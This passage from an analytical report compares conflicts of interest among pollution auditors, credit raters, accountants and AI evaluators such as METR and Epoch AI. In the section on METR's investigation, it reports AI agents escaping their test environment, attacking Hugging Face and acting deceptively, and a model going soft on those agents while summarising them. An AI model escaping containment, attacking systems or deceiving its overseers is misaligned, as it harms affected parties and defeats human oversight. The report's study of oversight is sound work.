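About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less than those under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

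Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, because those were the ones the board was likely to punish after a truthful audit. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over, so those plants had little to fear from an honest auditor.

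### Why the experiment cannot show which change mattered

Half the plants got all four changes and the other half got none, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the changes. To separate their effects completely, the researchers would have needed a group for each of the 16 possible combinations, which would have left about 30 plants in each. They judged the sample too small to give meaningful estimates for each change.

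The parts probably also depend on one another. An auditor paid generously from a central pool can still invent the readings if no back-check is expected. If the plant still chooses its auditor, back-checks deter false readings only when the risk of exposure outweighs what the auditor gains from a reputation for leniency. Randomly assigned auditors will not take the measurements if the fee does not cover them. In the formula, random assignment reduced what an auditor could lose by being harsh, and back-checks raised the chance of exposure.

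Reported pollution at the plants under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors began receiving payments for accuracy at the start of the second year. This suggests that rewarding accuracy helped by itself. However, the researchers did not randomise the timing, and something else could have changed in the same months. The Gujarat results therefore don't prove that paying auditors from a central pool is enough.

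Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly by reducing harm from pollution. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The auditors were also measuring pollution, which a second team could measure again with the same equipment a few days later, unlike an AI model's tendency to deceive its makers.

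### Who pays for credit ratings

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors use ratings to choose bonds, and some regulations forbid pension funds and insurers from holding low-rated bonds. Investors paid for the ratings until the early 1970s, when rating agencies began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds. The change came as cheap photocopying spread, which let subscribers share ratings with people who hadn't paid.

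Moody's began charging bond issuers instead of investors in 1970, but its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did not do so until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While investors were still paying S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Because both agencies were rating the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the change.

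S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. According to Jiang and colleagues, that saved an issuer roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds expected to bring in higher fees or issued by weaker companies, which had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if payment had biased the ratings.

The higher grades may have been partly deserved. A company that pays an agency may also tell it more, and a better-informed agency may find that some bonds are safer than they look. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same period and found that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default than investor-paid ones. Companies with more optimistic issuer-paid ratings also went on to earn higher profits. Private information would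 help most in rating weak companies, so part of the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found could reflect either better information or favouritism. The link with higher fees is harder to explain by better information. Agencies may have both learned more from their clients and favoured them.

Having investors pay for ratings again would not guarantee neutrality, because investors have preferences too. An investor who already owns a bond would prefer an upgrade to a downgrade. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants' ratings were biased in favour of the paying investor's position. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to scrutinise the rating. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

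### Competition between raters

Legislators and regulators have often hoped that competition would improve credit ratings. Moody's and S&P dominated the credit rating business for most of its history. Then a third agency, Fitch, expanded through mergers, and its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this difference to compare how the two older agencies behaved under more and less competition.

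Where Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher grades, and their grades corresponded less closely to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's grades also became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, where Fitch's market share was low, companies with S&P's lower, "speculative" grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with its higher grades, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high.

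Becker and Milbourn think that competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects large profits for decades has a strong reason to protect its name, but it has less reason if rivals will take much of that business anyway. In the formula, competition therefore reduces the loss from exposure. More raters can also make it easier for a dissatisfied client to go elsewhere, but that was less of a danger in this market because Moody's and S&P rated practically every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer paid.

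Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) challenged this result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They argued that hidden differences between industries could affect both Fitch's growth and the level of ratings, and when they adjusted for those differences, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. Becker and Milbourn had anticipated the problem and tried several checks, including one that predicted Fitch's later growth from its position in 1995. But Bae and colleagues did not accept the assumptions behind those checks, so the finding is best treated as disputed.

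The effect of competition also varies between markets. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to raise ratings to win business. Becker and Milbourn also cite research on stock analysts, where competition seems to help. Investors pay indirectly for the analysts' recommendations they use, and they find out within months whether a forecast was right. A bond may not mature for 10 or 20 years, so a lenient rater can stay respected for much longer.

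*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, argues that concern for reputation can keep credit ratings sound whoever pays for them, and that rules tying banks' capital to ratings have probably distorted them more than payment by issuers has. Such rules give an issuer a reason to want a high rating even if no investor believes it. The same could happen with AI audits if a law or an insurance policy required a certificate and nobody read the report behind it.

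### Factory audits

Global clothing, electronics and toy brands buy from factories they do not own, and many hire auditors to check those factories for child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified weeks earlier that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions.

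*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one of the world's largest factory-auditing companies conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The company's auditors reported fewer violations when the factory, or an agent that shared its interests, paid for the audit than when the brand paid.

One objection is that better factories might be more willing to pay for their own audits. Short and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing audits of the same factory at different times. They also found that the brand nearly always decided who would pay, and their interviews suggested that a factory's record of violations did not drive the decision. These are good reasons to suspect that who paid affected the audit results. But nobody assigned the payer at random, and no second team inspected the factories after the auditors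 left, so the study can't be used to count the violations that auditors missed or ignored. The evidence from Gujarat is stronger in both respects.

The brand is also an unusual payer. It doesn't own the factory, and a scandal there could ruin its reputation, so it has a reason to want the auditor to report problems. In this respect, the brand is more like an insurer paying to have a building inspected than an AI developer paying for an audit of itself. But a brand that needs cheap goods quickly may still prefer not to hear about every violation.

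Auditors also reported fewer violations when someone on the team had inspected the factory before, even after the researchers accounted for the number of earlier audits. Familiarity may make auditors friendlier to managers, or they may keep looking for the same problems and miss new ones. Moore and colleagues would expect both. Less experienced and less well-trained teams also reported fewer violations, so a company that replaces its auditors to keep them independent may end up with less skilled ones.

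### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Houston energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using complicated partnerships to hide its debts. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. According to an internal memo about the meeting, they were worried about Enron's accounting and noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year.

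Andersen had an internal group of experts whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group on Enron. Staff also moved regularly between the two companies, so some auditors were examining the work of former colleagues and possible future employers.

In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen had revenues of about $9 billion a year, so risking all of it for $52 million, or even $100 million, in fees from Enron would have made no sense if its partners had expected this outcome.

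Andersen's partners had some reason not to expect severe punishment over Enron. The firm had also audited Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company that overstated its profits by $1.43 billion over five years, and the SEC fined Andersen $7 million for that audit in June 2001. The partners who handled Enron also had far more to lose than the firm did if Enron left. Some of them may have believed the accounts, as the theory of moral seduction would predict. A single case is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. It also cannot show that the consulting work was to blame, because the audit fee alone was large enough to tempt someone.

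### Studies that found no harm from consulting fees

*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam, 2002) found no link between the consulting fees auditors earned from American companies in financial trouble and whether they issued going-concern opinions, which are public warnings that a company may not survive the coming year. It found no link for audit fees or total fees either. The paper tested an assumption, common after Enron, that consulting fees had corrupted auditors generally. Clients hate going-concern opinions because they can frighten off lenders and hasten the collapse, so if consulting fees made auditors lenient, those who earned more of them should have given fewer warnings.

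Other studies have reached conflicting results on whether selling consulting to audit clients affects audits. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson reported in 2002 that companies that bought relatively more consulting from their auditors were more likely to manage their reported profits. A year later, Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew showed that this result depended on how researchers measured the fees and the profits. Moore and colleagues list several more papers on each side. DeFond and Jieying Zhang reviewed the field in 2014 and found little consistent evidence that consulting fees lowered audit quality, although investors often suspected that they did.

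DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam suggested that auditors feared lawsuits and a damaged reputation more than they valued the fees. The formula supports this explanation for companies in serious trouble. When a company goes bankrupt without a warning from its auditor, everyone can see the omission and investors have a reason to sue, so the chance of exposure and the loss are both high. A company close to failure also has few future fees to offer. Even a fairly compromised auditor might therefore issue a going-concern opinion when one is needed. An auditor who accepts a generous estimate of next year's sales at a healthy company runs much less risk, and this study would not detect that leniency.

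These studies could also compare only clients who paid more with clients who paid less, because American law required all the companies in them to choose and pay their auditors. If payment by the client makes every auditor somewhat lenient, these comparisons could miss the effect. The Gujarat experiment and S&P's switch in 1974 are more informative because the payer changed, and in both cases the reports were more favorable when the company under examination paid.

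The results conflict less than they appear to. An auditor in Gujarat who invented a reading had little reason to fear discovery, because the board hardly read the reports and the smoke had gone by the next day. The auditor of a large American company faces investors, lawyers and journalists who will go through its work if the company fails, though the strength of that pressure has varied. In 1995 Congress passed a law, with the accounting industry's support, that greatly reduced how much auditors could owe in securities fraud cases by limiting them to their own share of the blame. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a market with a few large firms have more reputation to protect, but note that recent American history shows reputation is not enough without regulation.

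### Which restraints apply to AI evaluators

AI evaluators have reputations to protect. The field is small, its members read one another's work, and a non-profit known for flattering developers would struggle to attract staff or donors. Their scarcity also protects them for now, but Becker and Milbourn's disputed findings are at least a reason not to assume that evaluators would stay honest in a more crowded market.

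When a company collapses or a borrower defaults, the public learns that the auditor or credit rater was wrong. An AI evaluator that understates a danger may never be exposed this way, because the danger may not materialise, the developer may quietly fix the fault, or a newer model may replace the one tested. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the evaluation because they lack the same access. A developer that influences the timing, scope and publication of an assessment can also often get a mild report without asking anyone to soften it.

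In January 2026, AI evaluators still had no oversight board like the one for financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommended creating one. They also wanted legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, as long as careless auditors remained liable. That condition is hard to get right because protection from lawsuits makes it safer for an auditor to publish bad news but also reduces the penalty for missing problems.

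Heavier penalties could not easily make up for a low chance of exposure. If the same $2.4 million were at stake as in the earlier example, but the chance of discovery were only 1%, an auditor would need to have more than $240 million to lose for honesty to be more profitable. Unlike Andersen, a non-profit with a few dozen staff does not have that much to lose.

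## Conflicts of interest among AI evaluators

METR does not accept payment from AI companies, so it has no fees to lose. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, or at their direction, and depends mainly on foundations and individual donors, with a small contract from the European AI Office (METR). In an earlier appeal for funds, Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI, wrote that it was then open to donations from developers' staff, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

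A conflict of interest is a tie that gives an evaluator a reason to prefer one finding over another, whether or not it acts on that reason. Fees are one such tie, but an evaluator may also use the developer's computing resources for free, need its permission to see the next model, own its shares, sell it a product, or depend on a donor who has invested in the developer. METR still accepts free use of developers' models, and its best-documented conflict comes from an unpaid investigation.

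### METR's terms for the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety lab, to study the agents' behaviour (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Their work informed OpenAI's own analysis, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and gave the public an outside account.

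METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. OpenAI chose the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. It also left out some questions METR had recommended for such cases, including whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern and how it had arisen in training. OpenAI added a question about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misconduct. This was worth asking, but a positive answer could shift some of the blame to the test's designers.

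Two METR employees and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who was under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 records of agents' runs, including the agents' reasoning. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

OpenAI selected the first records itself, providing about 80 at the start and 200 more on request. METR doubted that they were complete, so it sampled messages the agents had sent and tried to find the run that produced each one. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and found that its selection covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited METR back and supplied nearly 1,200 records chosen by a simple search, which METR judged to cover the vast majority of that activity. OpenAI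 deserves credit for this, but METR had no right to the fuller set and had already offered to publish without it as long as it could describe the gap.

OpenAI also supplied free credits for its models, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Credits are a weaker inducement than cash because they can't be used to pay salaries. But in this case they determined how much the team could read, since many records were millions of tokens long. OpenAI raised the team's rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last. An investigator who relies on a company's computing to read its records cannot easily continue if the company withdraws it.

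The team used most of the credits on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report put Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The team saw no sign that Sol was lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had found that language models tend to rate their own writing above writing by people or other models, which was already a reason to worry about using a model this way. Using a competitor's model would have reduced the problem, but OpenAI would have had to let the competitor process its secrets.

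OpenAI let METR describe the general scope and terms of the work, but could redact any other non-public information. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR states at the top of the public version that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR also changed the emphasis and tone in places after hearing from OpenAI.

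METR discloses in a footnote that, as in its report on the four developers, it wanted to keep good relationships with companies. It also did not want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and few evaluators admit this much, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without these concerns.

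Refusing fees had not given METR control over publication in its ordinary testing either. METR (2026) disclosed in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. Lawyers can check a draft for secrets, but a communications team's job is to protect the company's reputation.

### FrontierMath and a client that owned the questions

Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models, with funding from OpenAI. It did not mention this funding when it presented FrontierMath in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. Epoch acknowledged the funding at about the same time in a revised version of its paper.

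More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, an online post alleged that they did not know of OpenAI's role even after the o3 announcement, and that most had believed only Epoch would use their work. Besides funding the benchmark, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions, and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

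Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that Epoch had made mistakes. He said its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have bargained harder for the right to tell the contributors. Epoch also said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. A reader of the post that set off the dispute, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, advised Epoch to get the agreement in writing. OpenAI staff denied having used the problems to develop o3. Epoch could not yet check this because it was still preparing the 50 questions that OpenAI would not see.

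In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 itself and got a score of about 10%, well below the score from OpenAI's own test the previous December. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, given it more computing power, and used an older set of problems, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch was nonetheless willing to publish a score that embarrassed its funder.

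Epoch has since become much more open. By April 2026, Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) carried a notice that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its larger donors and clients and commits the organisation to disclosing sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry.

Epoch's business relationship with OpenAI continued after it was disclosed. In 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, which raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar (Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). Epoch lists a 2026 "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its work for OpenAI, so a company whose models are evaluated on the test apparently had a part in correcting it. The stable rankings are mildly reassuring, because corrections that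 favoured OpenAI should have moved its models up. Google DeepMind also engaged Epoch in 2026 to evaluate one of its systems on FrontierMath, a test for which a competitor owns many of the questions.

### Shares, jobs and products

Meta's investment in Scale AI created a conflict of interest because Scale already had many of Meta's competitors as clients. Scale supplied leading developers with training data written or labelled by people and also published rankings of their models. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on advanced AI.

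Rival clients reacted within days. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, although it had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. OpenAI ended its work with Scale but said it had begun doing so before the deal. Scale said it remained independent and would not give Meta its customers' information. In July, Scale cut about 200 jobs, or 14% of its staff.

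Google and OpenAI had an obvious reason to worry about secrecy, because a data supplier can learn a lot about what a developer is trying to teach its models, but they could protect themselves by ending their work with Scale. People who read Scale's rankings had no contract to end, and Meta now owned almost half of the company that ranked Meta's models against its rivals'. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, would require an evaluator to disclose such a stake.

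Individual evaluators can have similar ties. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that evaluation organisations often hire from AI companies, and these recruits may hold shares they cannot yet sell. Epoch invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It discloses this and argues that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most. That may be sound financial planning, but it means an organisation trusted to measure AI progress profits when investors' enthusiasm for AI raises share prices.

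An evaluator's future job can create as much of a conflict of interest as a past one. Besiroglu left Epoch in 2025 to co-found Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. Nothing suggests that his plans for Mechanize affected how he handled FrontierMath, but an evaluator who may soon want developers as customers has a reason not to offend them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for moves in either direction between AI companies and audit roles.

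Gray Swan, a specialist red-teaming firm, has interests that could bias it in opposite directions. It sells a filter that blocks attacks on AI models, so it benefits commercially when its tests show that models are easy to break. But it might also prefer OpenAI's models to do well, because its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and became chair of the board's safety committee. Five months after he joined, OpenAI's system card for o3-mini reported results from Gray Swan's public arena, where people compete to break models' safeguards. These interests are a reason to examine the method closely, but they don't show which way to adjust the score.

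### Donors who have invested in developers

Non-profit evaluators can refuse developers' money and still depend on people who own part of a developer. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, makes this charge about SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices. It says SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. It also says that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on the rating method, and that SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts.

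Anthropic's 2021 announcement confirms that Tallinn led the round. The allegations about SaferAI's funding, adviser and policies rest on the newsletter, which includes no reply from SaferAI and contains careless errors in its figures elsewhere. For example, it describes a possible $37.8 billion pledge as roughly seven times $336 million, when it is more than 100 times as much. SaferAI's accounts and a response from SaferAI would be better evidence.

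The article also reports, in SaferAI's favour, that the group publishes its method and has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, although it consistently ranks the company first. Tallinn's interests are also mixed. He has spent years funding work to reduce the dangers of AI, so he may want a harsh rating of Anthropic more than a flattering one.

Organisations other than SaferAI have similar ties. Epoch lists $600,000 from Tallinn in January 2025 and $646,000 in 2026 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he backs. METR also lists the fund among its supporters, although the newsletter praises METR for diversifying its donors. METR says its ban on donations covers developers' employees, but its summary of the policy does not mention developers' investors.

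The largest donor in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. The newsletter found no evidence that this had affected any grant. Still, Coefficient accounts for about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations for which Epoch gives amounts, or 96%, so losing Coefficient would be far harder for Epoch than losing OpenAI.

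### Why evaluators struggle to meet the fee limit

Auditing standards set thresholds for how much a firm can depend on fees from one client. Britain's ethical standard bars a firm from auditing a listed company that is expected to regularly provide more than 10% of its fees, or an unlisted company that would provide more than 15%. The international code for accountants sets the threshold at 15% for clients of major public interest. A firm that exceeds it must first get an outside review of the audit, and normally has to resign only after five years.

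An audit firm with hundreds of clients meets these limits easily, but an AI evaluator may have only a few possible clients. If its clients pay equal fees and it has no other income, it needs at least ten clients to meet a 10% limit and seven to meet a 15% limit. METR's comparison of frontier developers in early 2026 covered four. An evaluator paid equally by those four, with no other income, would get 25% of its income from each.

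An evaluator could reduce the share of its income that comes from each developer by earning money elsewhere. If it has four developer clients and each can supply no more than 10% of its income, at least 60% has to come from other work or donors.

| Frontier clients, paying equal fees | Share from each with no other income | Other income needed for a 10% limit | Other income needed for a 15% limit |
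|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| 4 | 25% | 60% | 40% |
| 6 | 17% | 40% | 10% |

Deeper audits make it harder for an evaluator to keep each contract within a set share of its income. Suppose one contract at the highest levels of assurance is worth $3 million a year. The evaluator would need a total income of $30 million to keep that contract within 10% of income, or $20 million to keep it within 15%. An organisation with a few dozen staff would have to grow a great deal, or find many customers outside frontier AI, before it could accept one thorough audit. Work outside frontier AI could also take its best people away from the models it is supposed to understand.

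Large firms can easily meet a limit on the share of revenue that comes from one client, even when they shouldn't. Enron's $52 million in fees was only about 0.6% of Arthur Andersen's annual revenue. Accenture has revenue of roughly $70 billion a year, so a hypothetical $200 million a year from Anthropic for evaluation would be about 0.3%. Yet Faculty, the Accenture business doing the work, could come to depend heavily on Anthropic. Applying the limit to the unit or partner responsible would catch more of these cases, but it would also make the limit harder for small specialists to meet.

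A fee limit also does not cover METR's main form of dependence. No developer pays it fees, but its partnered evaluation reports all depend on access from OpenAI or Anthropic. If METR applied a 15% limit to access instead of money, it would need at least seven developers to grant it access.

### Telling a conflict from a bias

A conflict of interest is a reason to check a finding, but it does not prove bias, which is a consistent error in one direction. The FrontierMath affair proves a conflict and a late disclosure, but not that OpenAI's access inflated o3's score. METR's footnote is stronger evidence of influence because METR says its relationships affected how it handled the report, though softer wording does not necessarily make a conclusion false.

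SaferAI's rankings are harder to interpret because Anthropic's first place could reflect either bias or better practices than its competitors'. Comparing them with rankings from a rater that has no tie to Anthropic would help. The best-known alternative, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, also put Anthropic first in 2025, but Tallinn co-founded that institute.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) measured a distortion in Chatbot Arena, a prominent AI ranking in which website visitors vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. Some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Scores vary by chance, so choosing the highest of 27 makes a model look better than it is. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed the size of the effect. Several of the researchers worked for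 Cohere, a competing developer, so the study also had a conflict of interest.

That study measured the effect of letting some developers choose which results to publish. It did not test whether evaluators write milder reports because a developer pays them or controls their access. The best evidence on that question is still about pollution auditors, credit raters and accountants. It gives more support for being suspicious of AI evaluators than for any estimate of how far off their findings are.

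Researchers could test for such bias by giving several evaluators the same model and the same access, varying who pays them, and comparing their reports. A cheaper test would have a second team repeat a finished investigation. For example, OpenAI already has the 1,300 records that METR studied. If a team that needed nothing from OpenAI read them and wrote its own report, the differences between the two reports would give some idea of how much METR's judgement calls mattered.

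## Who is responsible when an outside check fails

An evaluator with no conflict of interest can still miss a danger. The developer may have sent it the wrong version of the model, or the tests may have left out the dangerous feature. Anyone the model then harms will want to know who should have caught the problem, and outsourcing lets each organisation involved blame another.

### The problem of many hands

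In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected the two usual answers because blaming whoever is in charge may punish someone who could not have prevented the harm, and blaming only the organisation either makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all.

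Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, considers each person's responsibility separately. On his account, people are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped to cause it, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He sets strict limits on these excuses. An executive who should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were likely cannot plead ignorance of the particular mistake. Nor can people excuse themselves by saying that someone else would have done the same, because everyone involved could then say so and nobody would be responsible.

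Computing has made the problem worse. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) finds that four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996 also apply to machine learning. One is many hands, and another is ownership without liability, when companies claim all the rights of owning software but disclaim responsibility for the harm it does.

### How a hazard can pass through four organisations

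Suppose a developer about to release a model hires an audit firm to check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The model will eventually read photographs as well as text, but that feature is not ready, so the developer limits the audit to text. The audit firm has no biologists, so it hires a small specialist firm to do the tests. Subcontracting is reasonable here, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it when one organisation lacks the necessary range of skills.

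The specialist spends nine days on the text version and finds nothing alarming. It notes on page 31 of its report that it did not test photographs. The audit firm condenses the report into a paragraph, writing that specialists found no evidence of serious danger. A regulator receives the paragraph, confirms that the audit firm is accredited, and files it. Two months later the developer switches on the photograph feature, and a user with dangerous aims photographs his failed experiments and gets good advice on fixing them.

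The developer can truthfully say that it relied on independent experts, who reported no serious danger. The audit firm relied on qualified biologists for the tests and on the developer for the scope. The specialist tested everything it received, disclosed what it had not tested, and relied on the audit firm to pass that on. The regulator relied on an accredited firm, and no law required it to repeat the tests. Nobody who could have delayed the photograph feature had read the crucial warning, even though it existed in writing before the release.

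Thompson advises describing the failure more narrowly. It may be impossible to say who caused the attack, but somebody at the audit firm left the sentence about photographs out of the summary, and somebody at the developer approved the new feature without asking for another test. Both could have acted differently. But Thompson accepts that the individual faults in a disaster often add up to much less than the harm. Leaving out a sentence is a small mistake, and few people would think it fair to hold the person who made it responsible for everything that followed.

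### Experiments on delegation and blame

So far nobody in this example has wanted to avoid blame, but laboratory experiments suggest that some people delegate to avoid it or to profit from something they would hesitate to do themselves.

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which some players repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Players could hire an agent who gave little away without having to tell the agent to be selfish. Similarly, a developer could get flattering reports without asking for them, by rehiring the vendors that write them.

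In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured who gets blamed when one person hands a decision to another. They put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. Player A could choose a fair division, with five points for everyone, or an unfair one that gave nine points each to A and B and one point each to the other two. A could instead hand the choice to B, who then had to make it. One of the two remaining players could then give up a point to take as many as seven away from the others.

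When A chose the unfair division, A lost an average of 4.27 points and B lost 0.75. When A delegated and B chose the unfair division, A lost 1.31 and B lost 3.96. The combined punishment was about the same, 5.02 points in the first case and 5.27 in the second, but B bore most of it when A delegated. Leaving the decision to a die protected A less than delegating to B did, with A losing 2.98 points if the die produced the unfair division.

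The students in A's position seem to have expected this. Only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. A also earned more by delegating, an average of 5.93 points after punishment, against 4.80 for choosing the fair division and 4.73 for the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, A delegated 53% of decisions in the first five rounds and 66% in the last five, and the punishers did not learn to hold A responsible.

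Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a measure of responsibility, which predicted punishment better than measures based on the outcome or the players' intentions:

share of responsibility = rise in the probability of harm caused by one party's action ÷ total rise caused by all parties

The calculation starts with the probability that observers expected before anyone acted. In the photograph example, suppose they saw a 10% chance that the danger would get through. The developer's narrow scope raises this to 30%, the specialist's decision to mention the gap only on page 31 raises it to 40%, the audit firm's summary raises it to 90%, and the regulator's failure to ask for the full report makes it certain. The total rise is 90 percentage points. The audit firm caused 50 of them, so it bears 56% of the responsibility. The developer bears 22%, and the specialist and the regulator bear 11% each.

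Now suppose developers set narrow scopes so often that observers expect one from the start. The starting probability is then 30%, and the developer's decision adds nothing to it. The developer's share of the responsibility falls to zero and the audit firm's rises to 71%, although everyone has behaved as before. If people assign blame this way, a bad practice stops attracting blame once it becomes normal. That is a good reason not to use the measure as a moral standard. Thompson would not accept it as one either, because the developer could still have chosen a wider scope.

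Other experiments show that using an intermediary does not always help the person who uses one, or harm the recipient. Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame*, had a spokesperson announce someone else's decision. Recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision-maker more often and more heavily for an unfair decision, apparently because of how the spokesperson delivered the news. A developer that cites an evaluator to defend its own choice might get a similar reaction. Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, found that people who chose to make the decision themselves gave recipients less than agents did. Similarly, 60% of the players who were delegated the decision in Bartling and Fischbacher's main experiment chose the fair division.

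An agent's kindness may also matter less than the contract. Szymczak (2026) gave agents a flat wage and unenforceable instructions, and let them help or harm a third party. The instructions still shaped how agents treated the third party, and agents with more generous dispositions gave no more than the rest. If vendors behave similarly, conscientious staff will not make up for a contract with a narrow scope.

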